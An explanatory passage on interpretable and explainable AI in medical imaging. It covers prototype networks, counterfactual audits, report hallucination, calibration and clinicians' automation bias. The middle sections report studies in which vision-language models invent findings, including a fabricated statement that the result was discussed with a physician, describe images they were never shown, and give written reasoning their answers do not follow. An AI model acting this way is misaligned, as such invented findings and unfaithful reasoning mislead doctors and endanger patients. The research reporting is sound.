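Radiologists often learn from past cases, and prototype models imitate this. ProtoPNet (Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares parts of a new image with prototypes, small patches from training images that the network has learned to treat as typical of a class. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapts this method to masses on mammograms. It classifies the edge of a mass as circumscribed (sharp), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (spiky), and spiky edges suggest cancer.

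A CNN first turns the image into a grid of 14 by 14 positions, each described by 512 numbers. The model measures the squared distance d between each position and each of its 11 prototypes, then converts it to a similarity score:

s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If it is 0.0001, a distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4 and a distance of 9 gives 0.1. For each prototype, the model averages the nine highest similarities in the grid. A weighted sum of these averages gives a score for each type of edge, and a second weighted sum gives the probability of cancer:

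m = −16 · circumscribed − 10 · indistinct + 6 · spiculated

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−((m − 155) / 100))

For example, scores of −8, −5 and 10 give m = 238 and a probability of 70%. If the circumscribed and spiculated scores were 10 and −8 instead, the probability would be 4%. Barnett and colleagues note that doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 2%, so both patients would have one. They argue that a probability alone is therefore of little use, and that a model's output needs to include reasons a radiologist can check.

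The explanation is faithful in that the model calculates its answer from these similarities, but the network can still learn the wrong prototypes. When Barnett and colleagues applied the original ProtoPNet to mammograms, only 51% of the area that its prototypes matched most strongly was inside the marked lesion. They had a radiologist mark the relevant parts of 30 images and penalised the model for matches elsewhere. With this and other changes, the figure rose to 94%, though only 41% of the area was on the part of the lesion's edge that the radiologist considered relevant.

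Doctors also can't see why the network scores two patches as similar. They see the patches and the score, but the network computes that score by comparing 512 unnamed numbers, which may reflect brightness or grain as much as the shape of the edge. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (Yang, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) later added prototypes of different sizes, which helps match both broad and fine features but doesn't show what makes two patches alike.

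### What interpretable design costs in accuracy

Both studies compared their models with ordinary networks trained on the same images. Koh and colleagues also tested theirs on photographs of 200 species of bird:

| Task and measure | Interpretable model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Knee arthritis, typical error in grade | 0.418 to 0.435 | 0.441 |
| Bird species, share wrong | 19.9% to 24.3% | 17.5% |
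| Edge of a breast mass, AUC | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Cancer in a breast mass, AUC | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Interpretability did not reduce accuracy in the knee and edge tasks, where radiologists already had names for what the model needed to find. This supports the argument of Rudin, a co-author of the mammography study, that interpretable models need not be less accurate. The evidence on cancer is weaker because the test included only 75 masses. The AUC of 0.84 has a confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.94, so the true loss in AUC could be zero or much more than 0.03. Radiologists who estimated the chance of cancer in the same masses reached 0.91, though they had more information than the model.

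The bird results suggest that some of the accuracy may come from leakage. The most accurate bottleneck model had an error rate of 19.9%, and its training let it adjust its concepts to help name the species. The two models that learned their concepts separately had error rates of about 24%.

The AUCs also leave out cases that an interpretable design can't handle. Barnett and colleagues excluded 620 of their 1,136 masses, mostly because surrounding tissue obscured the edge. A hospital with a similar mix of masses would need another way to assess more than half of them. The model also needs someone to mark each mass first.

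### Altered images

A counterfactual image is the patient's image changed just enough that the model gives a different answer. If a model classifies a mole as malignant, but as benign when the pigment is slightly lighter, the pigment affected the answer. Unlike a heatmap, a counterfactual can show the effect of colour or texture across the whole image.

The smallest change to an image that flips a network's answer is rarely informative, because it can be noise too faint for a person to see. Developers therefore train an image generator to produce a new image that resembles the original, looks realistic and gets the desired score. Wang and colleagues describe a method for making the images realistic, in which the generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.

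In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactuals to audit five skin-lesion classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*). They used two image collections, one of ordinary photographs and one of dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and trained a separate generator for each classifier on each collection. From each original image, the generator made one version that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these images without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

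The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. Four classifiers treated darker lesions as more suspicious, as dermatologists do. The fifth, ModelDerm, did the opposite on dermoscopic images, a type it had never been trained on. Some classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin or an overall pink tint, none of which is an established sign of melanoma.

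A generator can change several things at once, so DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of the pink tint separately by shifting the colour of 20,260 images. One classifier, DeepDerm, scored pinker images as more benign, while the Scanoma app scored them as more malignant. A change of lighting or camera could therefore shift the two systems' scores in opposite directions. The researchers could not run the same test on most other features because they had no reliable way to change one feature alone, such as the pattern of pigment.

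Darker skin around a lesion also tended to make the classifiers more likely to call it malignant. The generated images could not show whether the cause was skin tone or lighting, but either could lead to more false alarms for patients with dark skin. The effect was strongest in a classifier trained only on images of light skin.

A classifier that responds to the same features as a dermatologist isn't necessarily more accurate. Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists about which image looked malignant, yet other classifiers were better at identifying melanoma. The method can also miss patterns that people can't see or describe. How often a feature appeared doesn't measure how strongly it affects the score. The audit required ten generators and many hours of dermatologists' time, so it suits a developer or regulator better than a doctor assessing one patient.

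### Invented findings in written reports

A written report seems the most natural explanation because radiologists explain their own diagnoses that way. Vision-language models can write one for any image, but they sometimes invent findings, an error known as hallucination. Estimates of how often they hallucinate vary widely, partly because researchers count different things.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, compared five medical models with radiologists on X-rays of 478 emergency patients. Three chest radiologists rated the reports without knowing who or what had written them:

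| Source of the report | Contained a hallucination | Acceptable with minor changes or none |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 74.3% |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 84.5% |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 71.4% |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 41.1% |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 63.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 65.6% |

The study counted as hallucination only information that a single frontal X-ray can't supply, such as a comparison with an earlier scan. One model generated a statement that someone had discussed the result with a physician. Reporting a collapsed lung that wasn't there counted as an ordinary error. AIRead's results show that a model can nearly eliminate such hallucinations, although one of the study's authors is affiliated with AIRead's maker. The radiologists' reports had a median length of five words, and trainees wrote many of them, so the study didn't compare the models with specialists at their most careful.

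In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models on 856 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and found at least one invented or missed finding in 62% to 82% of answers, depending on the model. The figure for GPT-5.1 was 71%. They took the correct answers from labels based on the original reports. As described earlier, those reports often omit an enlarged heart, which was among the findings the models most often "invented", so some of these may have been real. One of the three prompts also asked for possible diagnoses even when the X-ray was normal, which invites speculation.

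GPT-5.1 made an error in 87% of its full descriptions but only 30% of its answers about one named finding. Asking narrower questions is safer, partly because a short answer has less room for mistakes, but it gives the doctor less of an explanation.

AI reports on more complex scans need more improvement. In *MRI2Rep* (2026), two radiologists accepted 75% and 70% of AI reports on liver MRI, compared with 95% and 100% of the original reports. About a third of the false findings were in patients who had already had a tumour destroyed, because the treated tissue can look like active cancer.

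Some invented findings would not harm a patient. *RadMatch* (2026) planted errors in reports, all intended to be clinically significant, but radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant. Errors that models make on their own may be more or less serious than these.

### Answers that do not depend on the image

A description of an image is poor evidence if the model would have written it without the image. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, tested this by replacing the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with blank ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 55.3%, largely because it refused to answer. Three other models lost only 2.4 to 8.5 percentage points. Models described specific abnormalities in a heart tracing even when they were shown a blank image instead.

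The questions included the patient's history, so it was acceptable to reach the right answer without the image. But presenting a guess from the history as something seen in the image is a fault, because a radiologist who took it for a second reading of the scan would be counting the history twice.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images altogether. Leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing images without expressing doubt in more than 60% of cases on average. In a separate comparison on six benchmarks, models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It outscored radiologists by more than 10% on new questions from the same benchmark, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones, even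 though it had no access to the X-rays.

It is harder for a hospital to tell whether a model has used an image than whether one was attached. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) swapped each image for a similar one with a different correct answer. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical tests, compared with 48 to 61 on general ones. Part of the difference may be that the models started with lower accuracy on medical questions. The researchers then trained a model with a reward for changing its answer when the image changed. It became 6.7 points more accurate than the original model, but when they scrambled the images, it kept the same answer 70% of the time, up from 52% before the training.

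Models differ in how much they use images. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), small models lost about 7 to 20 percentage points when researchers withheld the image, so the image contributed to their answers.

Challenging the model doesn't tell a doctor whether it used the image, at least in the one test so far. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) used the same 60 Italian questions and challenged the model's answers without giving a reason. The model changed 62.5% of its diagnoses when it had the real image and 51.8% when it had a blank one. Almost all the changes were from right answers to wrong ones.

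### Whether the written reasons lead to the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the answer may not depend on it. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, such as "left" to "right" or "present" to "absent", then letting the model continue as if it had just written the edited text. If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should change to match the edit.

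It did so in 73.5% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma, on questions that mostly had yes-or-no answers. When the researchers presented the same edited text as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%. The reasoning therefore usually affected the answer, but the answer did not follow from it in more than a quarter of cases for LLaVA-Med and more than a third for MedGemma. Both models were least likely to respond to a change of side, which is worrying because confusing left and right can lead to surgery on the wrong organ.

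A model's answer can follow from its written reasoning without being based on the image. For example, a model could describe a mass in the right lung that isn't there, then correctly conclude from that description that the patient might have cancer. When Bhowal and colleagues replaced the image with a grey one, both models relied more on the edited text.

Asking a model for reasons can also make its answers less accurate. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that models often answered medical image questions less accurately when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. A hospital that wants written reasons should therefore test the model with them switched on, because a test without them may overstate its accuracy.

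## How explanations change doctors' decisions

An explanation improves a doctor's decisions only if it helps her tell good advice from bad. In the earlier example, a radiologist and a model disagree on 140 of 1,000 cases. The model is right in 95 of them and she is right in the other 45. Suppose she accepts the model's answer in 70 of the 95 and in 20 of the 45. With the 855 cases that both get right, she is correct 950 times. If explanations lead her to accept ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones, she trusts the model more but is still correct 950 times.

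The most useful experiments give doctors some advice that is deliberately wrong and measure how they respond, because asking doctors whether they trust a model can't reveal this problem.

### Biased advice, with and without heatmaps

Jabbour, Sjoding and colleagues (2023) ran one of the largest of these experiments, with 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was a cause.

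Each clinician in the study reviewed two cases without AI and six with it. The AI advice came from a reasonably accurate model in three of the six cases and from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one such biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap with each prediction.

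Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The advice changed their accuracy as follows:

| Advice | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points, and even that difference could be due to chance.

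These heatmaps revealed the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so the common complaint that heatmaps don't show what the model used can't explain this result. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the map was highlighting bone, realise that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, and give the model's score less weight. The participants were general hospital clinicians, and radiologists might have done better.

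These figures suggest that, without heatmaps, biased advice of this kind would outweigh the benefit of the good advice if it came with more than about one case in five. Clinicians would then do worse than with no AI at all. With heatmaps, the limit would be about one in three, although that figure depends on small differences between the groups.

### Marked regions and example images

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Their review includes a 2022 experiment that compared two kinds of explanation among 220 US physicians, most of whom were trainees and 132 of whom were radiologists.

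Each physician examined eight chest X-rays, first alone and then with advice from a fictional AI tool. The advice was correct for six and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, which the tool had supposedly found similar to the patient's. Radiologists on the research team prepared both kinds of explanation, so they were probably clearer than those real software produces.

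| | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with example images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians clearly did better with boxes than with the other kind of explanation when the advice was correct. They did slightly worse with boxes when it was wrong, but that difference could easily be chance, especially as each physician saw only two such cases. If both differences are as large as measured, boxes are better overall unless the tool is wrong more than three quarters of the time. But every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than none.

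The researchers also wanted to know why boxes had helped, so they measured what they called "simple trust", or roughly "reliance without verification". They calculated how closely each physician's final diagnosis matched the advice and divided this by the seconds the physician had spent considering it. A physician who fully agrees after ten seconds scores 10% per second, and one who fully agrees after 40 seconds scores 2.5%. Quick disagreement gives a large negative score.

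Physicians who saw boxes scored higher on this measure, whether the advice was right or wrong. Physicians can agree quickly without being careless, because a box around a broken rib lets them check it in seconds. But if they check wrong advice properly, they should disagree with it more often, so the higher scores for wrong advice are a warning sign.

The physicians seemed unaware that boxes made them more accurate when the advice was right. They didn't rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful than advice with example images.

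### Trust rises more often than accuracy

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image-reading AI. They counted the results of studies that had measured each outcome explicitly. "Safety" here means whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice uncritically:

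| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Some of the improvement in the second row came from the AI's advice rather than its explanations. In one of the studies with a positive result, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. Nearly all of the gain came from the prediction, and the extra 0.8 points from the heatmap was not statistically significant. When the explanation prompted a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

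Most of the 51 studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Jackson and colleagues' review, which left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, found less favourable results. Explanations increased trust or similar attitudes in four of ten studies. They improved performance in five of 13, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The two reviews aren't fully comparable, because Jackson and colleagues also included some studies without images. An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), found that trust rose in five of ten studies.

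A fall in trust is a good result when the AI's advice is wrong. Explanations reduced trust in wrong advice in two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, but made clinicians more likely to accept it in three others.

The largest randomised study in Ud Din and colleagues' count had 118 participants, who were not medical experts. Counterfactual images scored better than two kinds of heatmap for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the result is weak evidence of how doctors would react. A more relevant experiment, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, is missing from the count because people, not software, designed its explanations. Heatmaps didn't reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without numerical details.

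More detailed explanations can even make clinicians less accurate. When researchers gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model, the clinicians found them harder to understand and performed worse than with the simplest version. Clinicians may also overestimate how well they understand an AI's output, as participants often did when rating themselves in a study of 27 ophthalmologists.

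### What doctors say and what they do

For *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 28 doctors and five medical students. Almost nine in ten agreed that AI should explain its diagnosis. They then judged correct and incorrect AI diagnoses with eight kinds of explanation and with none. Across all of these, half the participants trusted the false diagnoses.

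Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, and participants rated them as less understandable than no explanation. Participants gave the best ratings to a box on the image combined with a written report, but with that combination 32% of their diagnoses were still false and 20% were partly false. Each kind of explanation was shown with only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis, so some of the differences between explanations may be due to the X-rays.

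Two studies of radiologists found that explanations could change attitudes without changing many decisions. In one, *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026), ten radiologists judged how far lung cancers had spread. They made their own assessment, then saw an AI recommendation and finally an explanation of it. The researchers had deliberately altered one recommendation for each radiologist. All three kinds of explanation made the radiologists more willing to adopt the AI, but only one of about 30 assessments changed after an explanation.

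Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, had twenty radiologists assess lung nodules on CT scans with advice from an AI. Half of them also saw a list of each nodule's features, such as its size and edge, and trust fell significantly in that group. The researchers suspected that this happened when the features didn't support the model's estimate of cancer. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they changed their assessments after seeing the AI's advice.

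Only four of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review tested AI with explanations in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while checking chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia. The model was very accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study, at three centres, found that AI with explanations improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound. The results may differ because the emergency physicians also had symptoms and laboratory tests to consider, whereas grading an artery depends mainly on the image.

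### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, even when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known radiology experiment on this bias, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

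| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures exaggerate the danger in ordinary practice because the system was wrong far more often than real products are, and no patient would suffer from a mistake. The table also compares wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the radiologists. Still, the experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can follow a bad suggestion. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) also reports that experience gave no protection when the suggested rating was too low, an error that could lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer.

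Radiologists can also rely too much on the absence of a warning. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This is better evidence of harm than the BI-RADS experiment because it compares the same readers with and without AI. However, the study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

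Explanations that mark suspicious regions don't help doctors find a cancer the model has missed, because the model leaves that area unmarked. They could even make doctors more likely to miss it, if doctors assume the AI has checked unmarked areas and found them normal.

Experience seemed to offer more protection against false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings, so false alarms may still have a smaller effect on experienced readers.

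In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label. Doctors may therefore be reacting to uncertainty and a confident second opinion more than to anything special about AI.

Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to stop its wrong suggestions from misleading them. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately about written cases when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it.

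### Gaining little from good advice

Doctors can also make mistakes by ignoring a model that is right. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without seeing an AI model's estimates. The AI gave no explanations. The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimate and a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100.

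On average, the AI reduced this error by less than 0.1 points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on individual radiologists ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a worsening of 1.3. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor having used AI before predicted who would benefit.

Less accurate radiologists didn't reliably gain more from AI either, although people often assume they do. Yu and colleagues explain how a study could wrongly support that assumption. A radiologist who does badly on some cases through bad luck will probably do better on them next time, with or without AI. If a study uses those cases both to identify weak readers and to measure their improvement, AI will appear to cause gains that would have happened anyway. When the researchers deliberately used the same cases for both, they found a strong link between poor performance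 and benefit from AI. When they used separate cases, the link was no longer statistically significant.

The size of the AI's error mattered much more. When its estimate was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' error fell by about 0.7 points on average. When the estimate was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8 points, enough to cancel the benefit of about 25 good estimates. Errors that large were rare, but errors of 20 to 40 points also made radiologists less accurate.

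A small gain from good advice doesn't prove that radiologists ignored it. If a radiologist already gives a healthy patient a 2% chance of pneumonia, even perfect advice can improve that estimate by only two percentage points. The evidence that doctors under-use a model's advice is clear only if the model alone does much better than doctors do with its help.

Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex diagnoses from written cases rather than images. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, held on to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted that diagnosis, but the trial didn't test these possibilities.

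Results from imaging vary more. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a study of 61 readers and 360 prostate MRI scans, in which AI raised sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. But *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which pooled studies of three-dimensional mammography, found that AI assistance did not significantly improve the performance of either junior or senior radiologists.

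Experts seem more likely than non-experts to under-use AI advice and less likely to over-use it. In Jackson and colleagues' review, experts followed AI less often than non-experts in half of the studies that compared them, and the other half showed no clear difference. An expert who is more accurate than the model loses little by ignoring it, but one who is less accurate on a particular task, perhaps because the finding is rare, would do better to follow its advice more often.

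Explanations may help more when doctors use AI advice too little than when they use it too much. Two studies in the review found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice, and marked regions did better than example images when the advice was right. There is much less evidence that explanations help doctors reject wrong advice. Explanations are therefore most likely to help when a model is usually right and its users are too sceptical.

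### Loss of skill

Doctors may get worse at working without AI, even if it helps them while they use it. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly. It looked at colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of colonoscopy quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI into routine work with the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors who performed them found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before and 22.4% (145 of 648) after. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

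The doctors may have become less watchful because they were used to the AI pointing out growths. But the study didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, so the patients examined without AI after it became available may have differed from the earlier patients in ways that the adjustment missed. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts. The result justifies checking doctors' unaided performance, but it doesn't prove that AI erodes their skill.

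Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* points out that if AI moves a scan to the top of the list because it has detected bleeding, trainees already know what to look for, so they don't get to practice searching a scan that might be normal. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence on how it affects their later performance.

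### Making doctors think first

One proposed safeguard is to have doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. This preserves an independent opinion and gives trainees practice. But a doctor who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, so the safeguard could increase under-use of the AI.

There is little evidence on how the timing of advice affects clinicians' decisions. One study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that clinicians and AI did better together when the advice came before the clinician's own assessment. In the experiment with boxes and example images, physicians looked at each X-ray before they saw the advice, but they still usually reached a wrong diagnosis when the advice was wrong. They might have been more resistant if they had been required to write down a diagnosis first.

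Another approach is to make doctors less likely to agree with the AI automatically. Both studies with a positive safety result in Ud Din and colleagues' review took this approach. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of a single answer. This "judicial" format improved both their accuracy and how well their trust matched the quality of the advice. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases and had to draw their own conclusions, which raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both studies are too small to settle the matter, but the idea is sensible because a doctor who has to weigh two arguments or compare several cases can't simply approve a highlighted area.

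Friction also takes time. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe research in which doctors and pharmacists making decisions about cancer drugs skipped explanations that were long, repetitive or slow to use. The participants helped design alternatives, such as a confirmation step before a decision takes effect, or a suggestion that challenges the user's usual choice. A radiologist who reads hundreds of images a day would soon click through such a step if it appeared every time, so it would be more practical to show it only when her reading differs from the model's.

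However doctors react to the advice, recording their first readings also lets a hospital compare first and final diagnoses with later biopsy results or follow-up scans. The hospital can count how often the AI led its doctors from a wrong answer to a right one, and how often it did the opposite. It could also see whether the first readings were getting worse over the years. Sánchez proposes similar checks on disagreement and unaided skill, but notes that nobody has yet shown that these checks make patients safer.

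## Confidence scores and referral to a doctor

A reliable confidence score could help a doctor decide when to follow a model, even if nobody can explain the model's answer. If 95% of patients with a score of 0.95 have the disease, and 55% of those with a score of 0.55 do, she knows which results to check most closely. Most neural networks' scores are not that reliable without correction.

### Why a raw score is not a probability

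CheXNet's last step converts any sum into a number between 0 and 1, but that number doesn't necessarily match how often patients with that score have pneumonia. Training also tends to push scores towards the extremes. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the loss by moving a score from 0.9 to 0.99. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this left networks overconfident on new images. During one stage of training, a network's error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse.

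CheXNet's training gave extra weight to rare findings, which can distort scores even more. If 1% of training patients have a finding, a network trained with those weights minimizes its loss by giving a score of 0.5 to a patient with a 1% chance of having it, and 0.92 to a patient with a 10% chance.

Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. Researchers sort patients into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share who have the disease:

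ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |o_m − s_m|

Here n_m is the number of patients in group m, n is the total, o_m is the observed share with the disease and s_m is the average score. (Guo and colleagues use a version that compares a network's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer is right.) Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients for pneumonia:

| Average score | Patients | Patients with pneumonia | Gap in percentage points | Score after correction |
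|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 76 (19%) | 14 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 66 (33%) | 13 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 134 (67%) | 13 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 162 (81%) | 14 | 0.81 |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 14 + 0.2 × 13 + 0.2 × 13 + 0.2 × 14, or 13.6 percentage points. A low error doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave all 1,000 patients a score of 0.438 would have an error of zero but would not distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

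The last column shows the effect of temperature scaling, which divides the sum z by a constant T before converting it to a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on the validation set. Here T is 2, so a z of 2.94 becomes 1.47, and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.81. Dividing every z by the same number leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. In Guo and colleagues' tests on everyday photographs, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of one 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

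### When the disease is rarer

As the earlier example of screening and clinic patients showed, the same positive result means different things at different disease rates. So does the same score. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, give the formula for moving a calibrated score r from a hospital where the disease rate is π to one where it is π′:

r′ = a·r / (a·r + b·(1 − r)), where a = π′/π and b = (1 − π′)/(1 − π)

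An image might score 0.80 for pneumonia at a hospital where 30% of patients have the disease. At a hospital where 2% do, the proportion of patients with pneumonia is 0.067 times as high and the proportion without it is 1.4 times as high, so the same image should score 0.16. A doctor there who read the original score as an 80% chance of pneumonia would overestimate the risk fivefold.

Temperature scaling can't correct this. The change in disease rate lowers every z by about 3, but dividing z by a constant can never move a score from above 0.5 to below it. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested the problem on 30 medical image tasks. Calibration generally worsened as the mix of diagnoses moved away from the one used in development. The only method that kept calibration good throughout adds a constant to z as well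 as dividing it, and fits both numbers using the expected disease rates at the new hospital. It requires an estimate of those rates but no newly labelled images, and it assumes that the disease looks the same in both places. Of 53 papers that used the same image collections, only one mentioned recalibration.

Kina and Petersen applied the same idea to a shortcut, the chest drain in patients with a collapsed lung. They treated patients with and without a drain like two hospitals with different disease rates, and recalibrated a network's scores as if the rates were equal. The AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 in test cases where the drain was misleading, and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 where it pointed to the right answer. This trade-off is good if the aim is to find untreated patients, but the test sets were small and the software must be told whether each patient has a drain.

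### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar ones

If an X-ray fits pneumonia and heart failure equally well, a score of 0.5 can be the right answer, and more training images won't help the model tell which one the patient has. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, for example when a model trained on adults receives a child's X-ray. The model's score may not reveal this uncertainty, because the model produces a score for any image. A pneumonia detector will give a score to an X-ray of a skull, and that score may be close to 0 or 1.

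An ensemble is one way to estimate this second type of uncertainty. Developers train several networks of the same design from different random starting weights and compare their scores. If five networks give an image 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, all five scores mark it as ambiguous. If they give 0.05, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but the training data have not determined how to read such an image, and a doctor should disregard the average.

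Networks that learned from the same images can also share a mistake. If a chest drain predicted a collapsed lung in the training data, all five networks may rely on the drain and agree with high confidence. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites comparisons in which ensembles and similar methods did not consistently outperform a single network's confidence score.

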